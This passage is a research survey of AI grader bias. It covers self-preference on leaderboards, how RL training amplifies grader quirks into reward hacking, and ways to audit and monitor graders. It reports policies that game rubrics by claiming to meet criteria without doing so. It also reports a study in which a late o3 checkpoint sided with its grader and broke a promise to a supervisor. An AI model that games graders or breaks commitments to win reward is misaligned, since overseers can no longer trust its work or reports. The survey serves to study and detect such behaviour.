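If a grader's overall verdict depends on things outside its instructions, its verdicts on the criteria in those instructions should fail to predict the overall one. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests from Chatbot Arena users. Four graders compared each answer with a baseline model's answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The paper fitted a regression to predict the overall verdict from the verdicts on the five criteria, first using a weighted sum and then adding squares and interactions.

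| Grader | Variation in the overall verdict that the criteria leave unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

These figures, which come from four graders that are now old, are upper limits on hidden preferences, and probably loose ones. Graders were prompted to decide for each task how much each criterion should matter. A grader that did so would give correctness more weight on a mathematics question than on a poem, and a regression with one set of weights for all tasks would leave that difference unexplained. Also, when the software could not read a verdict, the researchers recorded it as "no preference". This affected 13% and 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's judgments in the two runs without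 reasoning, compared with 0.06% for GPT-4o mini.

Most pairs of the five criteria also had rank correlations above 0.93, so a model that did well on style nearly always did well on correctness. Feuer and colleagues interpret this as the grader failing to tell the criteria apart. However, two features of the setup would raise the correlations even for a discerning grader. The models ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 that is worse at nearly everything, and the rubric stated that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness. Whatever the cause, a benchmark with such highly correlated criteria gives little evidence for a claim such as "better on style but worse on correctness".

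Arena-Hard Auto then converts the verdicts into Elo-style ratings. It turns five grades of preference into wins and losses, counts each strong preference three times, and estimates a single strength for each model. A weighted sum of the criteria explains 99.8% of the variation in these ratings. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the ratings hide the uncertainty in the verdicts.

The 99.8% is less surprising than it looks, because it describes the ratings of whole models, not single verdicts. Averaging over 500 questions removes most of the noise, and with only about a dozen models in a set, five criteria can fit the ratings closely almost automatically. Converting verdicts into ratings also hides why a model ranks where it does. The ratings look equally tidy whether the part of the verdicts that the criteria failed to explain was noise, which averaging removes, or a consistent preference,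 which stays in the ratings.

In another test, scoring each criterion separately instead of all together changed the scores substantially but left the models' ranking mostly the same.

### The same answers, ranked by different graders

Ayyagari ran each of four graders ten times at the most repeatable setting, which shows how much of a ranking is noise and how much depends on the choice of grader.

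Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard between two runs, but its top one, top three and top five models were the same in all ten runs. The average Kendall's tau between its rankings was 0.96. Tau between Gemini's ranking and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 0.64, meaning they disagreed on about 8 of the 45 pairs of models. Between Gemini's and Claude Sonnet 4.6's, it was 0.42, or about 13 pairs. Noise within each grader is too small to explain these disagreements.

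Some of the disagreement between graders may have arisen because the study cut off answers at 2,048 tokens, and the graders may have penalised unfinished answers differently. The graders agreed much more on AlpacaEval, with a tau of 0.87 to 0.96. One disagreement on Arena-Hard is consistent with self-preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only grader to rank itself above Qwen3-235B, and all three Claude graders reversed the order. Ayyagari notes that the cut-off answers could also explain this.

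*CyclicJudge* (2026) reports a starker case on MT-Bench, where three different models came first depending on which of five graders was used. Qwen tied for first when it graded itself, but the five graders together placed it last. On MindEval, four of the five graders ranked the models in the same order, so how much a ranking varies with the grader also depends on the benchmark.

None of these comparisons shows which grader is right. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) compared graders with human votes. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance, then had five current graders judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine models from 2025, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. No grader had written any of the answers.

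For each grader, the table shows the share of the vote it gave a developer's models minus the share people gave them, in percentage points. The places in the headings are the models' ranks by human vote. The last column shows how many of the 36 pairs of models the grader ranked in the opposite order to people.

| Grader | Google (1st, 4th) | OpenAI (2nd, 3rd) | Alibaba (5th) | Mistral (6th) | Anthropic (7th–9th) | Pairs reversed |
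|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +15.5 | +12.5 | −6.2 | −10.5 | −11.0 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −3.2 | −6.6 | −10.4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −19.0 | −15.9 | +10.1 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −16.9 | −15.4 | +7.2 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −11.4 | −7.4 | −14.5 | −12.5 | +24.5 | 15 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured its own developer's models more than any other grader did, yet it produced one of the two rankings closest to the human voters' ranking. Google's models were already near the top, so the extra credit widened their lead without moving them past many others. Claude Opus 5.5 gave Anthropic's models less extra credit, but those models were at the bottom and had room to move up. It ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while human voters ranked it seventh.

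Flash-Lite's apparent favouritism may also be partly an artefact. Each human verdict is one user's vote, and careless votes pull every win rate towards 50%. A more consistent grader with the same taste would therefore give strong models higher win rates than people do, and weak models lower ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, which is made by Anthropic, shows almost the same pattern, including a large bonus for Google's models.

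Preferences other than family preference can also distort a ranking. GPT-6 Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI's models but a very strong one for Anthropic's. People liked Anthropic's models least, so Luna's ranking looked almost nothing like theirs. Luna ran with reasoning switched off, which may partly explain this. All five graders gave Alibaba's and Mistral's models a smaller share of the vote than people did, and neither company had a grader in the study. This would happen if graders from the other three developers favoured one another's models, but it would also happen if all the graders shared a taste.

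The human votes record only what users of one website liked, so a grader may disagree with them because it gives more weight to correctness. Still, the results show that the choice of grader can matter more than the number of verdicts. People had a clear favourite, by a sizeable margin, in 23 pairs. With only 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably picked the same favourite in 22 of them. Even with 100 verdicts per pair, Sonnet, Opus and Luna failed to do so in 6, 8 and 16 pairs respectively, because the win rate they gave the people's favourite was below 50% or too close to 50% to tell.

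Self-preference can add to these distortions when the grader is also one of the models being ranked. Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, reported in September 2026 that model graders prefer their own responses 70% more often than people prefer those same responses.

### When the order survives

A preference does not change a ranking if it affects every model equally. Because d in the formula is a difference, a bonus that A and B both receive cancels out. A developer that uses its own grader to compare two versions of its model is therefore fairly safe from family preference, provided the grader favours both versions equally.

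Even an unequal bonus can leave the ranking unchanged if the gaps in quality are larger. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is a good test of this because it looks vulnerable to distortion. It measures how often models respond unsafely to 500 prompts involving risks to children, such as a request for help winning a child's trust under a false identity. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade each response from 1 (safe) to 5, and all three are also ranked on the benchmark. Opus's score counts for 70% of the average, GPT-5.4's for 25% and Gemini's for 5%. A response fails if the weighted average is 1.7 or higher, so a 2 from Opus is enough. If Opus gives a 1, GPT-5.4 generally has to give at least a 4 for the response to fail.

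The two Claude models came out best:

| Model | Responses that failed |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.9% |
| Grok 4.1 | 33.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.0% |

To see whether favouritism explained this order, the researchers fitted a regression to 7,489 individual verdicts. It had one term for each grader's strictness, one for each model's tendency to fail, and one for cases where the grader and the response came from the same family. The family term was −0.350 on the logit scale, so a response with a 30% chance of failing under an unrelated grader would have about a 23% chance under a related one. The regression covered only five of the seven models, one from each family, so the family term measures how graders treat their own responses.

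With that leniency removed, the other four models were still more likely to fail than Opus. The gaps were 0.92 for Gemini, 0.95 for Grok, 1.03 for Kimi and 1.83 for GPT-5.4. The smallest gap is more than two and a half times the family effect, so favouritism on this scale could not have put Opus ahead. GPT-5.4 came last even though it was on the panel that graded it. When the researchers took Opus off the panel, Opus still had a low failure rate and GPT-5.4 still had a high one.

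The order in the middle of the table is less certain. Gemini, Grok and Kimi score within 0.11 of each other, less than a third of the family effect, and only Gemini is on the grading panel. Its grades carry 5% of the weight, so they are very unlikely to have decided the order, but they might have on a panel that gave them more weight. The models did compare differently when Gemini graded alone. Gemini was also the least stable of the three graders and agreed least with the parents and clinicians who labelled a sample of responses. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues did not include Fable 5 or GPT-5.5 in the regression, so it doesn't directly test Fable's first place.

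Few leaderboards have gaps as wide as the one between Opus and GPT-5.4. Awuni and colleagues compared their family effect, 6.7 percentage points of the vote, with the gaps between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval in May 2026. Eight of the nine gaps were smaller than the effect, and the median gap was 1.09 points. The family effect and the AlpacaEval gaps measure different things, so this does not prove that any of those models is misranked. In their own experiment, they compared a balanced panel of four graders with panels in which one grader shared a family with one of the two competitors, and the outcome differed in 18.5% of comparisons.

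Even with an unbiased grader, the order of some adjacent models on a leaderboard is unreliable. In Ayyagari's rankings, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, 6 of the 9 adjacent pairs on Arena-Hard and 4 of the 9 on AlpacaEval were too close to separate, mainly because a different sample of questions could have reversed their order. More questions would separate such pairs, but if the grader favours one of the two models, the resulting order may be wrong.

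## How training turns a grader's preference into model behaviour

A grader's preference only distorts a model's score on a leaderboard, but in training it changes the model itself, because the policy learns to write whatever the grader scores highly.

### How a small bonus becomes a habit

Ideal training leads to the formula that Christian and colleagues used to compare base models:

P_trained(answer) = P_base(answer) × e^(β × reward) / Z

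A lighter penalty for moving away from the starting model means a larger β, and Z is again the scaling constant.

Suppose a grader adds a fixed bonus to answers with some feature, and the feature has nothing to do with quality. Answers with and without it then deserve the same range of rewards, so everything except the bonus cancels:

odds of the feature after training = odds before training × e^(β × bonus)

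If 1% of the base model's answers have the feature, the odds are 1 to 99. With a bonus of 0.5 and a β of 10, training multiplies those odds by e^5, or about 148. They become 148 to 99, so about 60% of the trained policy's answers have the feature. This increase raises the average reward by about 0.3 without making any answer better.

| β | Share of answers with the feature after training (1% before, bonus of 0.5) |
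|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 11% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 99.6% |

β and the bonus affect the result only through their product, so a bonus one-fifth the size leads to the same 60% if β is five times as large. A preference too small to change the order of a leaderboard can therefore dominate a policy's answers under enough optimisation. The result also depends on how often the base model produces the feature. A feature in 0.1% of its answers would reach 13% with a β of 10, and one that it never produces would stay at zero.

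The formula gives the end point of ideal training, but developers often stop well before it. It also doesn't show how fast the feature spreads, which depends on the algorithm. Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, often eight or sixteen, and the grader scores them. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes answers with positive results more probable.

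The subtraction removes uniform leniency but not a preference for a particular feature, and the division can enlarge that preference's effect. If eight answers are equally good and only one has the favoured feature, that answer's result is √7, or about 2.6, whether the bonus is 0.5 or 0.05. Noise and real differences in quality normally reduce this effect, but when the answers are otherwise tied, even a tiny preference can determine what the policy learns.

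### Creature words in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces several ChatGPT models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a training reward. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked its answers for verbal tics. It found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming at the time, but a larger one followed with GPT-5.4.

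Nerdy, a personality that users could choose, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of their mentions of "goblin". Its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as ChatGPT's other responses.

The Nerdy prompt asked for playful language, which explains part of the habit. To look for other causes, OpenAI compared answers written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

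These comparisons did not use counterfactual pairs. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the designers wanted to reward playfulness. OpenAI does not give the size of the bonus or say how it computed the reward, which may have come from a language model with a rubric, a reward model or something else. The case is therefore good evidence about training rewards, but not necessarily about model graders.

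OpenAI applied this reward only to answers written with the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without the prompt. The amplification formula would not predict this, because it treats each prompt separately. A real policy uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a habit learned on one kind of prompt can carry over to others.

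The habit could also pass from one model to the next, because finetuning a new model on an earlier model's answers may make it use the feature more often before it receives any reward. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the finetuning data for GPT-5.5, along with unusually many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these mentions in Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI does not report a comparison run without the reward, which would show how much of the behaviour the reward caused.

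### Adding a known preference to a grader

In an ordinary grader's scores, preferences are hard to separate from quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues got around this by adding preferences of their own. In CHERRL, their training environment, the policy receives

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the chosen feature, otherwise 0)

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. On each, four separate runs gave a bonus for specific words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a particular format. Qwen3.5-27B supplied both the ordinary score and the bonus, and the researchers tracked the two separately. The bonus was large, since they counted an answer as successful if its ordinary score was above 0.5.

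Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking, with the policy collecting the bonus more and more often while its ordinary score levelled off or fell. Hacking began between step 68 and step 478. It did not occur with blessing phrases on VerInstruct or with the format on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that these features were so rare in those tasks that the policy hardly ever earned the bonus.

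| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Onset of hacking (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common a feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers before any hacking began. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both. Self-praise's ratio of 0.53 means the odds of finding it in a successful answer were about half those for an unsuccessful one.

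On both tasks, hacking began sooner when the odds ratio was higher, probably because GRPO makes a whole rewarded answer more likely, including the parts that did not contribute to the reward. Early in training, the policy improves by writing more answers like its good ones, so any feature that accompanies good answers becomes more common, and more groups contain an answer that earns the bonus. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, so learning to avoid bad answers also reduced self-praise, and the bonus had to outweigh this effect.

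Three runs per task provide little evidence. If the odds ratio were unrelated to the onset, both tasks would still show this exact order by chance one time in 36. Each feature's initial frequency may also have affected the timing.

Once hacking began, most features spread quickly. The exception was the format on VerInstruct, which the small policy had difficulty producing. When the researchers asked it for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. The format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may be one reason a bigger bonus did not speed this up.

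The hacking did lasting damage to the model. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. After training with the self-praise bonus, it scored 36.1, lower than before training. It scored 44.4 with the bonus for specific words and 43.2 with the bonus for blessing phrases, losing most of the gain from training in both cases.

Another model grader might not detect the damage. The policy that learned self-praise on VerInstruct fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on a test of instruction following, but on the model-graded Arena-Hard it scored 10.5, above both the original model (10.3) and the one trained without a bonus (8.5). Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the learned habits may match the preferences of Arena-Hard's grader.

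### Features that spread without a bonus

A feature can spread even if the grader gives it no bonus at all. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact expression for this. Let w be the factor by which a training step multiplies an answer's probability, and let s be 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Then

change in the feature's share = covariance of w and s

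The Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait, also describes how training changes a model's answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are good, and a training step multiplies the probability of good answers by 1.2 and that of bad ones by 0.8. If 30% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones contain a list, the share of answers with lists rises from 20% to 22%, even though lists did not affect the grades.

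To test the equation, Soubki and colleagues trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint about which of the four options was right, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. When they were right 25% of the time or less, it largely ignored them. The equation closely reproduced the measured changes, but it accounts for a change between two checkpoints and can't forecast later changes.

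The reward in this experiment had no flaw, and following the hint was a good way to earn it. A strange habit in a trained model therefore does not prove that its grader favoured the habit, and removing a preference from the grader may not remove the habit.

A grader can also pass on a preference that no reader would notice in the answers it grades. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained two small models to write lists of invented syllables or numbers. Each model's grader was its own base model, with a prompt or finetuning that gave it a favourite animal. The reward was the log probability that this grader assigned to the list. The researchers compared pairs of training runs whose graders had different favourite animals.

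In 17 of 48 settings, the policy's own preference shifted towards its grader's favourite animal. Graders gave higher scores to syllables that shared letters with that animal's name, and the favourite animal also affected whether they scored large or small numbers higher. When Kim and Choi removed only the difference between the two graders' scores, the shift disappeared.

The effects were small. To illustrate the scale, they describe a shift that changes the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%. In several settings, the animal the policy named hardly changed. They detected no transfer when the grader came from the other model family, which suggests that a grader closely related to the policy is more likely to pass on hidden preferences, at least at this size.

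### A weak grader's ordinary mistakes

Graders in real training runs have unintended flaws. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied how a policy responds to these flaws in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions on medicine and science, using a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, in some runs and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the graders' verdicts but was not used in training.

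Every 25 training iterations, the researchers looked at the rubric criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit the policy with meeting. They measured the share of these new credits, weighted by the rubric, that all three panel members rejected.

| Grader in training | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
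| GPT-4o mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The rise from 39% to 65% is more informative than either figure alone. A noisy grader creates a new credit when it wrongly changes its verdict from "no" to "yes", so new credits are more likely than old ones to be mistakes. Some would therefore be rejected even if the policy exploited nothing. But the rise means that a growing share of what the policy learned was ways to earn undeserved credit. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in medicine.

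Scores on HealthBench, which the researchers did not use in training, confirmed the difference. The medical policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader kept improving until the end of training.

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in all 53,447 cases of undeserved credit, and sorted them into three types:

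- **Partial credit for compound criteria (36.0%).** The criterion asks for several things, such as a drug and its dose, and the grader accepts an answer that has only some of them.
- **Content that is not there (34.6%).** The grader infers a claim that the answer never makes, or accepts a claim without the reason or qualification that the criterion requires.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The grader accepts a related idea, or any discussion of the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

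The weak grader gave about seven times as much undeserved credit as the strong one, but the three types of mistake occurred in almost the same proportions for both, and these proportions stayed nearly constant during training. All three types favour answers that touch on many relevant topics over answers that make precise statements, so a grader's carelessness can act as an unintended preference.

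### What a better grader does not fix

A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. In medicine, Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of models compare answers from the policy trained with the strong grader to answers from the model before training. The panel's models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the model from before training on 78.4% when they were not.

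The panel also rated both models on a scale from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The overall rating fell by 1.02.

The contents of the rubrics may explain this. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, those that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check factual accuracy or forbid something carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The policy's answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

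Across the four runs, training with the strong grader lowered overall quality less than half as much as training with the weak one. But even in the best run, which used the strong grader on science, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons without a rubric.

HealthBench is also limited as a check. The HealthBench score of the medical policy trained with the strong grader kept rising, while the panel judged the policy's answers worse overall. HealthBench's rubrics put 76.1% of their weight on things an answer should contain, so they may reward the same habit.

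Verdicts without a rubric are not gold labels either. The three panel models may share a bias against long answers, for example, and people did not make the overall comparison. The researchers also did not train with a corrected rubric, so the missing criteria are a plausible but unproven cause of the decline.

### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

A policy can also learn to describe a good answer instead of writing one. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first finetuned small Qwen2.5 models on answers by a larger one that had seen the rubric and been told to maximise its score. They then trained the small models with reinforcement learning, using Qwen3-32B as the grader. The penalty for moving away from the starting model had a weight of only 0.001, so it did little to constrain the policy.

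One science prompt asked for the derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics. The trained policy wrote that it had presented the derivation, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and that "the response meets the rubric criteria." This answer got full marks. After 600 training steps, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers.

The researchers had Qwen3-32B grade the flagged answers again, this time telling it to give no credit for mere claims of correctness and to quote the text that met each criterion about content. The average score of all 4,096 answers fell from 0.83 to 0.42. It fell to 0.40 when the researchers also removed credit where the quotation was missing or empty.

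The same grader gave about half the score once its prompt ruled out the trick, so it could recognise an empty answer. Its original prompt only instructed it to judge whether each criterion was met, and at that stage of training it gave credit when the policy merely claimed to have met a criterion.

Stricter instructions might also lower the scores of honest answers, and the experiment does not show by how much. The score of a comparison policy, trained differently before reinforcement learning, fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but the search had flagged just 1.7% of its answers, and the others kept their original scores.

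The comparison policy learned from the larger model's word-by-word probabilities for text the policy itself had written, rather than learning to reproduce the larger model's complete answers. Wang, Shi and colleagues suspect that the complete answers had taught the other policy to claim compliance, and that the grader then reinforced the habit. This explanation fits the amplification formula, in which a feature's starting share affects how far it spreads.

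Changing the instruction for the finetuning answers did not prevent hacking. In another run, the larger model was instructed to write complete answers, with no mention in the instruction of maximising a score. The policy then learned to write outlines with instructions to "provide" an example or "discuss" an effect, and the grader gave them credit. Regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

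Inflated scores also reduce the training signal. After 600 steps of the original run, all eight answers in a group got full marks on 41.2% of prompts. GRPO uses only the score differences within a group to update the policy, so the rubric no longer provided any signal on those prompts.

### Changing the criteria at every step

If the rubric stays fixed during training, a habit that satisfies a criterion such as "well organised" earns the policy credit at every step, on every prompt with that criterion. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by removing a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. All answers to the same prompt lose the same criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

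One study trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model on benchmarks outside the training data. In the medical run with the full rubric, both graders' scores rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%.

| Subject | Criteria dropped | Best score from Claude | Average score from Claude, steps 400–600 |
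|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not stop it. In science, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria missing. Smaller policies mostly gained less, and in one case there was no gain.

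The method leaves the average direction of training unchanged and adds noise, mostly to updates that depend on a single criterion. It works less well when criteria overlap. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested dropping similar criteria together, which improved the results further. Neither version should do much about a preference that affects every criterion, such as a tendency to believe confident claims, because scores on the remaining criteria would still reflect it.

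Yang and colleagues argue that bias in the stronger grader could not explain the divergence, because a fixed bias would shift its scores by a constant. That is true of leniency, but if Claude has a preference against a style that spreads during training, its scores will fall even if the answers are no worse. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the divergence alone can't rule out this explanation. As further evidence, they point out that the policy's answers became more uniform and template-like.

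### Noticing the change during training

The training grader's own score can't be used to detect the problem, because it usually keeps rising. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, it peaked at or near the last checkpoint, even where the panel's score had peaked long before. Checking with a panel does detect the problem, but it requires three calls to top models for each answer.

They also tested a measure that needs no second grader. The policy answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program then calculates how much less probable the same answers would be without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. Within each run, the measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and reached its best value within 100 steps of that score's peak. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

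Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that reads the prompts, answers, scores and rubrics in the training logs without being told which preference the researchers added. Its best version estimated the start of hacking to within 20 steps on average across six runs. Monitors that read each training step in isolation missed the hacking in three of those runs, probably because a blessing or a stock phrase looks harmless until someone compares early answers with late ones. All six runs contained hacking, so the result doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Unlike a search for biases before training, this kind of monitoring finds a preference only after the policy has begun to exploit it.

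### Policies that aim at the grader

In the cases so far, a policy could happen upon behaviour its grader preferred, and training then reinforced that behaviour. A more capable policy might work out what its grader rewards and aim for that directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking, because a policy may skip difficult tests out of habit, without any notion of a grader. A reward-seeking policy may behave well as long as it believes that good behaviour earns the reward.

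Asking a model what it would do for a reward is unreliable, because it may recognise the question as a test. The researchers changed the model's beliefs instead. They finetuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, according to which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of the style when the grader wants it and users don't − rate when users want it and the grader doesn't

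A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Other pairs of copies replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew from early to late checkpoints. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users, leadership and the law against one another, with no grader involved, so the trend is specific to the grader.

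A further experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
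| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both cases, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader wanted. The late checkpoint therefore broke its promise most often when it believed that its developer wanted honesty and its grader did not. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a known party, and the method usually identified that party. The measured grader gap was also much larger in a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to hack its rewards (86 points) than in the original (33 points).

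The trend across o3 checkpoints was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. Højmark and colleagues examined several explanations for the growth, including that later checkpoints might be better at absorbing or recalling the documents, and found none that adequately accounted for it. The evidence comes from one training run of a model that is now old, and other runs may differ. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, leads to the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely.

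Reward-seeking can develop even with a flawless grader, since attending to the grader is a good strategy under almost any reward. But it could make a grader's flaws easier to exploit. In the amplification formula, the frequency of a feature that the base model never writes stays at zero, and in CHERRL the policy seemed unable to exploit a bonus it hardly ever earned. A policy that could guess its grader's preferences, however, would not have to write the favoured feature by chance first.

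## Testing a grader for suspected preferences

Because training can turn a small preference into a habit, and a leaderboard can turn it into a false lead, developers should audit a grader before they rely on it. An audit covers preferences that someone already suspects. Finding preferences that nobody has named takes other methods, and the grader's own explanations are too unreliable to replace a test. The audit has five steps:

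| Step | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Compare verdicts with gold labels | How often the grader errs, and on which answers and contestants | Which feature caused the errors |
| Grade the same items again | How much verdicts vary by chance | Whether a stable verdict is a fair one |
| Swap the order of the answers | A preference for the first or second position | Any preference about the answers themselves |
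| Grade answers with a known score | Gross failures, such as credit for an empty answer | Small preferences between decent answers |
| Grade counterfactual pairs | The direction and size of a preference for one feature | Preferences for features that nobody tested |

### Agreement with gold labels

The gold labels should come from the task that the grader will perform, because a grader that does well on one task may do poorly on another. When Norman and colleagues ranked 21 graders by their agreement with benchmark labels, Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. A developer who adjusts the grading prompt to fit the labels also needs new examples for the final test, as Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* recommends.

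Raw agreement is a poor measure of a grader's accuracy when most answers deserve the same verdict. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a project at the National University of Singapore, 14 models checked whether feedback was valid. They accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Suppose a grader has rates of 96% and 25%, and 90 of 100 items are valid. It agrees with the labels on about 89 items, while a program that accepts everything agrees on 90.

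Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each gave verdicts at their usual rates without looking at the items. In this example it is about 85%, so the grader's kappa is only about 0.25, while the program that accepts everything has a kappa of zero.

Norman and colleagues report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Kappa's correction for chance explains only part of that gap, since 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts gives a kappa of 0.70. The rest probably comes from ties, which the 85% figure leaves out and the kappa seems to include. Agreement figures are therefore comparable only if they treat ties the same way.

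Kappa can fail to show whether errors are mostly in one direction, as in the earlier bullet-point example, so the developer also counts the errors in each direction.

A breakdown by contestant matters just as much. Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a grader that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. If a model is right a share θ of the time, its expected score is

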